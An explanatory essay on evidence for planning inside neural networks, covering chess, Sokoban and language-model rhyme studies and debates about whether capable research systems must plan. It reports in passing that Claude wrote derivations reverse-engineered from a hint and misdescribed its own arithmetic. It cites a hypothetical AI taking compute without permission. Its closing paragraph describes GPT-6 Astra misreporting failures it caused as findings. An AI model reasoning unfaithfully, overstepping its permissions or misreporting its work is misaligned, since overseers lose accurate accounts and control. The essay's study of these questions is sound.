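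The experiments that change Leela's activity are therefore more convincing than the probe. They show that information tied to a future move affects the present one. But in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. In puzzles without this feature, the effects were generally weaker, and cutting the special connection mattered less than cutting the other 4,095. Part of what the researchers found may therefore be a mechanism for sacrifices rather than a general method of looking ahead.

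### How far and how widely Leela looks

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether Leela compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined longer sequences and positions with two good options.

Cruz found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. The probe became less accurate for more distant moves, and for the seventh it was only somewhat better than on a random network. Some heads seemed to handle both nearer and more distant moves, which fits a general procedure better than a separate memory for each depth. But the results varied a lot between types of position. The head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the sequence ended in checkmate, and another head was more active when it did not.

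To look for signs that Leela compares lines of play, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which it gave two first moves roughly equal probabilities. Disrupting activity at the square of a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. We would expect this if Leela compares the two lines, and it comes closer to showing that Leela meets the condition that an agent evaluates its plans.

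Probes could find information about the opponent's replies, but disrupting the squares where those replies landed had little direct effect, unless a reply landed on the same square as one of the player's moves. This is puzzling, because a chess planner should take the opponent's replies into account. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may have been too obvious to matter, since they had selected puzzles with predictable replies. Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Leela seems to fall somewhere between the two, with a real but limited ability to work out consequences and many stored patterns for particular kinds of position.

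### A solution that the network does not play

A network may find the right move by looking ahead and still play a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reads out the move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the move read out from an intermediate layer was correct, but the final output was a different move. The paper collects 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues.

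The look-ahead appeared intact. A probe could find the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that Leela solved, and disrupting the relevant squares and connections had similar but somewhat smaller effects. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. In 97% of them, Leela's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

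Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers had learned a general preference for safe play. They tested this by changing Leela's activity so that it put less weight on the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had previously solved. The preference for safety therefore seems to be a major cause of the forgetting, though it is often useful.

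These puzzles show why the third condition needs its own test. Leela's look-ahead had some influence on its output, but a stored preference outweighed it. An investigator who had found only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move.

### An attempt that found no planning

Failing to find a plan is much weaker evidence than finding one. In one attempt to find plans in an AlphaZero chess network, researchers trained a decoder to reconstruct the board from the network's early activity, then applied it to later layers. They reasoned that if the network represented future positions in the same format as the present one, the decoder would show the positions the network was considering.

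The method had worked on a network trained to predict how many cells would be alive after a few steps of the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules turn cells on and off. The decoded boards had average correlations of 0.73 to 0.93 with the true ones. With the chess network, the decoder often produced the current position with seemingly random pieces added or removed, and only occasionally showed legal queen moves. The researchers concluded that the network might not be searching, or that their technique might have missed the search.

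Later results make the second explanation quite plausible. The Sokoban network stores its plan as directions on squares, and Leela seems to store information about future moves at the squares where they land. A decoder designed to find complete future boards would probably have missed both. The AlphaZero result is evidence against a plan stored as complete boards, but it leaves largely open whether the network plans in some other way.

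A negative result would be more informative if the researchers first applied their method to a network known to plan in a similar way and checked that the method found the plan. The Game of Life network was useful for testing the decoder, but it could not serve as this positive control because it had no actions to choose between.

### How often the networks plan, and about what

The chess studies do not show how often look-ahead affects Leela's moves. Jenner and colleagues kept only 2.5% of their original puzzles, and puzzles are already unusual positions with one clearly best move. This was a sensible way to test whether look-ahead exists, and they do not claim that Leela uses it in every position. To estimate how often it does, researchers would need to take random positions from ordinary games and measure how often disrupting information about later moves changes Leela's choice. In quiet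 positions, Leela may choose moves using stored judgement alone.

A learned planner may also work only in the game it was trained on. Bush and colleagues found signs of plans in a different type of network that played Sokoban, and preliminary signs in a DRC network trained on a small version of Pac-Man. But each network was trained on its own game, and the researchers say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

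Even within Sokoban, the planner has limits that come from its training. On a winding 40 by 40 board, the plan faded as it grew longer, and the network failed. Taufeeque and colleagues fixed this by slightly strengthening the weights that maintain and extend the plan. The planning method therefore worked on a much larger board, but only after this adjustment.

A change in the rules would probably be a bigger problem. The Sokoban network computes a new route for each layout, but it does so using rules memorised in its weights, such as that a push moves a box by one square. If boxes instead slid until they hit something, the network would presumably keep planning with the old rule until further training changed its weights. The maze robot's search, by contrast, could use a new rule as soon as someone supplied it.

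## Looking for plans inside language models

A language model writes one token at a time, so it could start a sentence without a plan for how to end it. Rhyming couplets are a good way to find out whether it plans ahead, because the last word of the second line has to make sense and rhyme with the first line. The same couplet could come from a model that improvises, writing the line word by word and finding a rhyme at the end, or from one that chooses the rhyme first and writes a line that leads up to it.

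### A rhyme chosen in advance

Researchers at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers found that the model planned ahead, although they had expected it to improvise.

Researchers broke Claude's internal activity down into features, which are patterns that each tend to appear with one recognisable concept, such as a word or a sound. At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also made the words "like a" more likely in the middle of the line, by strengthening other features that usually come before a comparison.

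The researchers then changed these features. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude wrote a line about "a powerful habit" instead. When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Making the same changes at any other word had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time. One poem began with the moon's gentle light, and Claude's second line originally ended in "night". With "rabbit" inserted, Claude instead described the moon lighting the path of a lone white rabbit.

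This is strong evidence that Claude had planned these endings early, since a change at the line break altered the whole line. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan ahead, or the method may miss some of its plans. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

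A newer method translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that for a simple couplet, the text showed Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end on "rabbit". This suggests that choosing rhymes early is not limited to one older model, although the text alone cannot show that the model uses the information in it.

### Tests for planning and improvising

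Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the distinction into a test for any model and task. They say that a model is planning for a later word if one of its features meets two conditions:

- The later word is among those that the feature promotes most strongly.
- Suppressing the feature early changes the next word and at least one word after that, and removes the later word from the text.

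If suppressing the feature has an effect only immediately before the later word, they call the behaviour improvising. They leave a case undecided if the word already appears in the prompt or if suppressing the feature makes the output nonsensical.

Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, answered the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The rhyme is as good as Claude's, but no feature met both conditions at any point in the line. One group of features responded to sounds and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features for "habit" had an effect only at the last word. The couplet shows that a model can rhyme well without planning, but one example can't show that Gemma-2-2B never plans a rhyme.

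The same model did seem to plan in some programming tasks. Of 60 short Python problems that it could solve, the test classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the other 36 unclassified. One of the planned tasks was to compute the nth tetrahedral number (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers), which is

T(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2) ÷ 6

When the model was about to write the opening bracket of this formula, features for the later "2" were already active. When these features were suppressed, the model wrote a different kind of program, which gave wrong answers.

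That meets both conditions, but the formula is standard, and the model could also have been reciting it from memory. A system that has memorised a formula may commit to all of it at the first symbol. The test therefore detects early commitment, which could come from either planning or memorisation.

Nainani and colleagues also tested the base version of the model, before it was trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. For the tetrahedral numbers, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign features made it write the correct formula. The researchers conclude that the instruction training improved the model's choice between plans but did not create its ability to plan. The tetrahedral example fits this conclusion, though the planned tasks may also have been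 harder.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

A simpler test uses English grammar. To choose correctly between "a" and "an", a model needs some information about the next word before writing it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". All the models did well when the answer was "a", which is much more common. The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

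Before choosing the article, the models had active features for the noun that would follow it, such as "accountant". Suppressing these features made "an" less likely in sentences that the models had completed correctly. Making them five times stronger greatly improved the choice of "an" in sentences that the models had got wrong, even in those with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features did not help. None of these changes had much effect on the choice of "a", so the models seem to use the coming noun mainly to override their usual article, "a".

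Two simpler explanations are possible. One is that the "accountant" features promote "an" directly, because the two words so often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features and repeated the changes. The effects became much weaker, so the "accountant" features must act largely through other features that help choose the article. The other explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. This is less plausible for a second task, in which the models had to choose "is" or "are" before writing how many dogs were left.

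Other studies also found evidence of planning at this very short range. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) used a probe to predict the word after "a" or "an" from the model's activity before the article. At best, the probe's top five predictions included that word about 90% of the time. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) pushed 23 open models toward a particular noun by changing their activity at the end of a question. This also shifted the choice of article in all 23 models.

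### Writing toward a rhyme

Writing a rhyme requires planning further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen distinguish forward planning from backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for the later one. They tested the Qwen-3 models for both, using 985 first lines of couplets.

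The largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. The researchers suppressed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The model then switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning.

To look for backward planning, the researchers took two versions of a line, one the model had written while being pushed toward a new rhyme and one it had written without the push, and deleted the last word of each. They then had the model complete both while pushing it toward the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often in both, so the line written with the push did not lead into the rhyme any better. The model seems to write most of the line without regard to the rhyme and take the sound from the first line as it nears the end. In a few couplets, larger models also had features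 that prepared short phrases such as "in the night".

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. They showed a model the second line of a couplet it had written, without the first line or the final word, and had it supply the missing word. One line, "And stood for years, enduring every", had ended in "trick" to rhyme with "brick". If the model had chosen the earlier words to lead to that rhyme, it should tend to supply a word with the same sound even without the first line. All 23 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, did this more often than chance.

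These results may not conflict. A model that plans only two or three words ahead would pass this test if it chose "night" just in time to write "in the", because those two words are enough to make "night" likely. Deleting the last five or six words would better test whether the model wrote toward its rhyme from the beginning of the line.

### Stored information and used information

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where in a couplet a model stores the coming rhyme and whether it uses that information. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families.

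They first trained probes to predict the final word of the second line. In the largest model of each family, a probe that read the model's activations at the line break did much better than one that read them at the next word, even though that word is closer to the rhyme. In the smaller Qwen and Llama models, neither probe did clearly better. In Gemma-3, the line-break probe did better at every size, and its advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion.

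To find out whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui turned to activation patching, the method that Jenner and colleagues used on the chess network. One of their couplets begins "She felt a sudden sense of fright". A model might go on to hope that dawn will end the night. The patching works as follows:

1. Run the model on the same line with "fear" in place of "fright", and save its internal activity at one token, such as the line break.
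2. Run it on the original line, but replace its activity at that token with the saved activity.
3. Let the model write the second line, and check whether it rhymes with "fear" or "fright".

In a successful case, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", even though the first line still ended in "fright". The table shows how often the new rhyme appeared when the researchers replaced the activity in all layers at one token. Each figure comes from five pairs of prompts, with 20 attempts per pair.

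| Model | Activity replaced at the first line's last word | Activity replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Replacing the activity at the last word is much like changing the word itself, so the high figures in the middle column show only that the rhyme depends on that word. The last column shows whether a model relies on what it has stored at the line break. Only Gemma-3-27B clearly does, and the other ten models all scored 7% or less.

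Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time showed how information about the rhyme moves. In the early layers, the rhyme depends on the last word. Around layer 30, it starts to depend on the line break instead, and patching a single layer there produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. Five attention heads carry most of this information from the last word to the line break. When the researchers replaced only what these heads had carried, the new rhyme appeared 57% of the time.

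To produce the rhyme, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3 70B apparently use the word "fright" itself rather than information held at the line break. Without the patching, the probes would have suggested that these models plan their rhymes at the line break too, because a token gathers information about the words before it whether or not the model later uses that information.

The other models may still plan, despite their low figures. Halfway through the line, a model could look back at "fright", choose "night" and write toward it. Gemma-3-27B, despite its high figure, may have stored only the sound that the line must end with by the line break, rather than a particular word. Any rhyme with "fear" counted as a success.

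Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test, so Gemma-3-27B is not the only open model that works this way. Size alone can't explain the difference, since Llama-3 70B is much larger than either. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested a set of smaller models on 8,640 lines of verse and found that changing features at the line break did not alter the rhyme in any of them, while making the same changes just before the rhyming word did. The paper describes the Claude result as "not recovered" rather than "refuted", because Claude is much larger and the features might miss some plans.

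### How far ahead the signals reach

Writing a couplet requires looking only about eight words ahead, but written reasoning can run to thousands of words, and a model's answer might be determined before the reasoning starts. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for this on 12 tasks with Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they had trained on the same tasks. At each point in the reasoning, they used probes to try to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length.

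In one task, the model worked through a list in writing to determine whether a certain digit appeared an odd or even number of times. With one digit left to count, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 51%, no better than a guess. After the last digit, the probability was 97% for the smaller model and 94% for Qwen3-32B. All the digits were in the prompt from the start, but the models had apparently not worked out the result even one step early.

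For questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few words of the reasoning. These predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning, so they probably reflect an initial guess rather than a finished solution. The probes also had difficulty predicting upcoming tokens. Their top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy generally fell after that. In the digit task, the probes could predict the length of the reasoning, but only because longer lists take longer to count.

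Xu and colleagues conclude that the models plan only a short way ahead. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that the models do not compute the answer before writing out the steps. One of their tasks, counting digits, involves no choice between actions, so there is little to plan. The same is true of another task, in which the model follows arrows from point to point to determine whether two points are on the same loop, because each point has only one arrow leading out. The study also relies entirely on probes, which could miss a plan stored in a form they cannot read.

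A hidden target can influence much more of a model's reasoning if the model does not have to compute the target itself. When Anthropic gave Claude a hard mathematics problem with a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backward from the hint, writing intermediate steps that looked like a derivation but were chosen to lead to the hinted answer.

Another possibility is that models plan far ahead but soon change their plans. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, suggest that text written by people is slightly unfamiliar to a model, so its first plan is uncertain. The plan should settle as the model writes more of its own text. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B each write 69 lists of 60 random human heights, and used the internal activity at each comma to predict the number that came eight tokens later. The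 predictions were poor early in the lists, but later they accounted for nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen.

These figures could arise without planning. The models always wrote their most likely next token, which can make a list repetitive and therefore easy to predict. Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the general point with a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far in advance, although the model is only following a rule.

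In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues had the models continue a list of random numbers scattered around a given average. Llama's first number was often too low. When the true average was 10, its first number averaged −1.9, compared with 9.4 when it continued a list it had written itself. But across seven averages, using its own list brought Llama's first number significantly closer to the true value in three cases and took it further away in two. For Qwen, none of the differences was significant. The evidence for false first steps is therefore fairly weak, and a biased first number need not come from a plan.

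### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Arithmetic is an example of how a model can produce new answers without planning or recalling the whole answer. In 2024 Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They found neurons that each respond to a narrow pattern, such as a number within a certain range, and make the answers that fit it more likely. Together these neurons usually produce the right answer, although no single one does the sum.

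Anthropic found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model adds 36 and 59 using two paths at once. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other determines the sum's last digit, which is 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The rule for adding 6 and 9 is a memorised entry in a small addition table, but the model uses it well beyond ordinary sums. The same feature is active when Claude predicts the publication year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Narrow stored rules can therefore generalise widely when a model combines them. When the researchers asked Claude how it had added the numbers, it incorrectly said that it had carried the one, as schools teach.

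Taking several internal steps also doesn't mean that a model is planning. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude first activates features for Texas and then reaches Austin. When researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. Like the patching for rhymes, this intervention shows that the model uses the intermediate step, but here it is only linking two facts and has no actions to choose between.

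### Is choosing a word early enough?

*Axes of planning in LLMs partial lit review* separates several meanings of "planning", including how far ahead a model looks and how many options it considers. The rhyme studies mostly measure how far ahead a model looks. Claude meets two of the three conditions that Bush and colleagues set for the Sokoban network, because it forms a plan when it selects "rabbit" and the plan guides what it writes. The third condition is that the model evaluates plans by predicting their consequences.

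There is little evidence that language models compare candidates by what they would lead to, and none of these studies tested for it. Claude represented two candidate words at the line break, and when the researchers suppressed one, it used the other. But it may have preferred "rabbit" only because it associates rabbits with carrots, without predicting what line either word would produce. The base version of Gemma-2-2B also had two competing targets in the tetrahedral task, and it followed the wrong one.

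A similar doubt applies to the way Claude writes toward "rabbit". Claude may be starting from the ending and searching for words that lead to it, like the backward search in the maze, or it may have learned that "like a" often comes before an animal. A move table with a separate page for every possible goal would behave much like a search, because a new goal would change every move. Inserting "green" shows that the ending controls the line, but it doesn't show whether Claude works out how to reach that ending or uses stored ways of reaching common words.

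An experiment could separate these possibilities by changing which lines a candidate word can lead to. Suppose the prompt forbids the word "like" in the second line. If Claude selects "rabbit" partly because it predicts a comparison that uses "like", the "rabbit" features should weaken at the line break and the "habit" features should strengthen. Forbidding an equally common word that neither line needs should make no difference. If Claude ranks the two candidates by association alone, it should still pick "rabbit" and then have to find another way to reach it while writing the line. A single prohibition might not be decisive, since Claude could predict a different line that also ends in "rabbit". The experiment would therefore need many restrictions, including unusual ones for which the model is unlikely to have a stored response.

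## What competence at hard tasks implies about planning

Searching for plans inside a network is slow, and most of this work has studied small tasks such as writing couplets and solving Sokoban levels. For much harder tasks, some people argue that success alone is enough evidence of planning. They say a system that can do original scientific research must be able to plan, whatever its internals look like. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (Gillen and Barnett, 2024) makes this argument as part of a case that powerful AI is likely to be dangerous. Gillen also defends it in the dialogue with MacDermott, who doubts it.

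### The argument from hard research

Gillen and Barnett consider systems that could do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Their argument has four steps:

1. Research on this scale runs into many varied obstacles that nobody can foresee.
2. A system cannot have a stored strategy for every one of them.
3. A system that succeeds anyway must work out strategies as it meets the obstacles.
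4. If it can do this for many obstacles, it can probably do it for others that nobody trained it on.

The history of science supports the claim about obstacles. During the Manhattan Project, scientists had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random samples to estimate quantities that are hard to calculate. Hodgkin and Huxley put electrodes inside a nerve cell to discover how such cells produce their signals. They could do this only because someone had noticed that some squid have extremely large nerve fibres. At the start of either project, people could have described the result they wanted but not the steps that would lead to it.

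Gillen and Barnett give two reasons why a system cannot store all the strategies it needs. The first is the amount of computation required. Suppose there are 40 kinds of difficulty and each obstacle combines five of them, which makes 658,008 possible obstacles. If a project meets 200, preparing for all of them takes about 3,290 times as much computation as dealing with those 200 when they come up. But many people can use the same AI model, and after about 3,290 such projects, preparing for everything would have taken no more computation than working out each strategy afresh. The second reason is stronger, because nobody could have prepared for an entirely new class of obstacle.

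The step from there to planning has a gap, because a stored pattern like the compass rule in the maze can cover many obstacles at once. Gillen and Barnett's conclusion is also mainly about behaviour. They expect a system that can do hard research to be "approximately consequentialist", which means that we can describe it well as choosing actions to bring about an outcome. For a purely consequentialist goal,

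P(success | final state, actions) = P(success | final state)

Whether the system achieved its goal depends only on the outcome, not on which actions led to it. Curing cancer is a goal of this type, while "always act kindly" is not. Gillen and Barnett expect the internals of such a system to be messy, as they are in people, so their argument doesn't cover how the system would arrive at its actions.

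For the last step, Gillen and Barnett reason that a system that has overcome a hundred obstacles on the way to a goal can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for such forecasts, puts the chance at (100 + 1) ÷ (100 + 2), or 99%. The formula assumes that the next obstacle resembles the first hundred. Gillen and Barnett mention a walking robot that recovers from a gentle poke but not from being knocked over. A hundred recoveries from pokes would be little evidence that a robot could recover from a fall.

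In the dialogue, Gillen tries to close this gap by comparing original research with an unwanted way of pursuing a research goal, such as getting extra computing power without permission. Gillen claims that any truly original six-month research project has more than ten parts that differ more from the training data than this does. If so, a system that can do the research has already coped with larger departures from its training. Gillen calls this the crux, and MacDermott had no refutation but was not persuaded. The comparison also depends on the missing measure of how far a task is from the training data.

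### Better habits instead of more search

MacDermott argues that existing AI systems improve by storing the results of more and more kinds of useful computation, so a more capable system may rely more on what it has memorised. Its stored evaluations and habits of thought may simply combine better, until the whole system behaves like a planner.

MacDermott compares two chess programs that use the same kind of tree search. One judges positions with a few hand-written rules, and the other uses very good learned estimates. The second plays much better, although internally it does no more planning than the first. This is a good reason not to treat every gain in ability as a gain in planning. But both programs search, so the example does not show that a system could become highly capable without planning at all.

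Gillen replies that if many stored pieces together produce planning that still works when new obstacles appear, we should predict the system's behaviour as we would a planner's, whatever the pieces are. Gillen accepts that storing plans and knowledge is very useful. But it helps least with new obstacles, because the system also has to notice which stored results no longer apply. After the walls in the maze move, nothing in the move table marks the entries that have become wrong.

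Part of Gillen's motivation was that language models often failed on easy variants of well-known riddles because they gave the answer to the familiar version. Gillen thought that written reasoning might fix this. But then another algorithm would be running on top of the language model, and what we know about the language model alone would not be enough to predict how that algorithm generalises.

### Knowledge that the planner does not reach

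MacDermott also describes a model with broad knowledge that developers train further on machine learning research. It learns to pursue research goals and finds strategies that people don't use. Some of these strategies are unwelcome, and the developers catch and penalise only some of the unwelcome ones. Yet the model never begins to search all its stored knowledge for ways to reach its goal. It could be better than people at research without being a fully general planner.

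Gillen finds this unlikely because research constantly requires a system to notice that it lacks some knowledge, obtain it and use it. A system that had practised this in thousands of contexts could presumably do the same with knowledge already in its memory.

MacDermott answers with the reversal curse, a failure in which a language model has learned a fact in one direction but cannot recall it in the other. A model may be able to answer who Tom Cruise's mother is but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, although both questions concern the same fact. Such a model could much more easily make a plan that depends on the first question than one that depends on the second. What a neural network can use in a plan may depend on how the question comes up, because the network does not store its knowledge as a list of statements that it could learn to read through, given unlimited time, whenever it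 needed something.

Gillen agrees that some facts are easier to retrieve in one direction, just as people who know the alphabet can't easily say it backward. But the methods for finding missing knowledge are more general than the facts. A system could prompt itself by thinking of a hundred related things, or consider where to look up the answer. These methods don't always work, but a system that does useful research must have some that usually work.

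This answer is convincing when the system knows what it is missing, but less so when an option never occurs to it, because then nothing triggers the search. A person who has never thought of taking the train doesn't notice a gap in the plan, though they would usually notice that they had forgotten a name.

### Arbitrary influences on strategy

MacDermott's last line of argument is that training can leave a competent planner with arbitrary conditions that affect which strategies it considers. The dialogue discusses three thought experiments:

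- Developers train the model to write only "blah" whenever the prompt contains "blah".
- They train it never to use the letter g in its written reasoning.
- They have GPT-4 grade its reasoning for similarity to the research style of the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, and reward a high grade.

In the "blah" case, MacDermott expects the model to learn a simple rule that bypasses its planning, not to search for ways of producing "blah". The other two kinds of training would probably change which ideas the model comes up with, not its goal. For example, a model that avoids the letter g might use a technique called "graph aggregation" less often just because its name contains that letter.

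Gillen at first thought the model in the "blah" case might or might not learn to bypass its usual algorithm, because a model uses the same weights for every token and might use the same algorithm too. MacDermott pointed out that the training examples would contradict all of the model's usual ways of predicting the next word, so training would strongly favour a bypass. Gillen then conceded the point for a single token but not for longer behaviour. MacDermott also suggested training a model to carry out a complicated algorithm, adding the "blah" training, and examining the model's internals to see whether it has modified the algorithm or bypassed it.

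Gillen expected the letter g to shift the model's strategy on problems with many solutions. If a problem has only one solution, training would reward the model for finding it, however many g's the solution's name contains. A model with the Schmidhuber style that spent six months on research and read other people's work might notice that it rarely had certain types of idea, and then try to have more of them. Gillen thought the style would last much longer if training had made it something like a goal.

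By this point, Gillen and MacDermott agreed that training can give a system influences on its behaviour that are not goals. As Gillen sees it, they still disagree about what happens outside training. MacDermott expects these influences to persist, while Gillen expects the system's planning to override them often. They published the dialogue unfinished, without settling this.

### Deep and shallow patterns

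Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about a similar question in 2021. Ngo expected that systems trained mainly to make predictions would lack much of what people use to pursue goals. They could understand the world better than people do and still be much less agentic, meaning less inclined and less able to pursue their own goals. Ngo saw GPT-3 as some evidence for this, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic.

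Yudkowsky replied that much greater ability would require deeper patterns than the shallow, memorised ones in GPT-3, and that deep patterns are hard to confine to one subject. He compared this to training a system to drive red cars. The system needs no training on blue cars because it already has nearly everything it needs to drive them. Similarly, the abilities people use to prove theorems have a lot in common with those they use to make tools or influence each other.

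They also discussed how to recognise a shallow system. Yudkowsky described giving it an example slightly outside its training data and watching it fail. He wanted to illustrate this with a model that can multiply 27 by 18 but cannot find the area of a 27-by-18-metre rectangle. He then admitted that Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, had shown that these two problems were quite close together.

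Ngo suggested that the limits might be in time instead. An agent trained on experiments that last hours or days might lose track of what it was doing after a week. Yudkowsky countered with the example of Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled, was trained on passages of about 380 tokens and could handle about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold extension and expected a hundredfold one eventually.

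Yudkowsky made an exception for mathematics. He imagined a system that proves the ABC conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of whole numbers that satisfy a + b = c. It might memorise a huge number of fairly shallow patterns by practising on its own, then succeed through "the sheer width of memory and sheer depth of search". He was not sure this would work, but his view of intelligence did not rule it out. Such a system would need something like AlphaZero's search to direct it, so it would be planning, though perhaps only within proofs.

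Science seemed different to him. A scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and look for an experiment that would distinguish between them, which requires planning actions outside mathematics.

### Proofs of long-open problems

AI systems have solved problems at least as famous as Yudkowsky's example. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as solved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

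These proofs are strong evidence for the second step of Gillen and Barnett's argument, that a system can't have stored everything it needs. A model cannot recite a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had written. It could find counterexamples to conjectures by trying huge numbers of examples, which takes less foresight than a long proof, but djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

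It is harder to say how new the methods were. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the papers on 372 open problems that OpenAI released in October, before the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One of those papers proves a weaker version of the hypothesis. The full hypothesis places certain zeros of a function on a single line, and the paper shows that they all lie within a fixed distance of it. The paper's stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible.

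Another paper in the release is about whether an algorithm can determine, for every equation of a certain kind, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they could not find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's proof does not need one. Finding a way around such an obstacle is close to what Gillen means by robust planning, although a finished proof does not show how the model found this approach.

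In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises a favourite trick in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric shape with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer cites the old saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they use again and again. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credits the papers with "clever new ideas". A system that had stored many techniques and learned to combine them could produce results like these, as MacDermott's account suggests, but so could a planner that chose each technique because of the later steps it would allow. The same uncertainty applies to human mathematicians, who both reuse tricks and plan.

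Announced proofs are also weak evidence for other reasons. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom note that companies tend to announce successes and not failures, and that it is often unclear how much people guided the work. OpenAI did disclose that it had posed about 4,000 problems. Its model produced results on about 9% of them, but according to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten. In a more controlled test, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and the others solved none. These results don't show that the systems cannot plan, because Bloom had picked the problems partly for their difficulty, and a system that plans can still run out of time.

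The larger limitation is that success in mathematics is only weak evidence for the last step of the argument, that the ability to plan carries over to other obstacles. In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm every line, the rules never change, and nothing outside the proof matters. The results make it quite likely that these systems plan within mathematics, at least when they can reason at length or use a search procedure, but Yudkowsky's shallow prover would do that too. Success at unfamiliar games such as those in ARC-AGI-3 answers only a small part of the question of whether the ability carries over.

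### Open-ended research

Results on research tasks from the same few months look much less like general planning. The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt by models that had never seen the human method achieved 15% of its improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing on experiments. Newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention.

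Epoch AI also gave models tasks from its own daily work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models and did not recognise that it had caused them.

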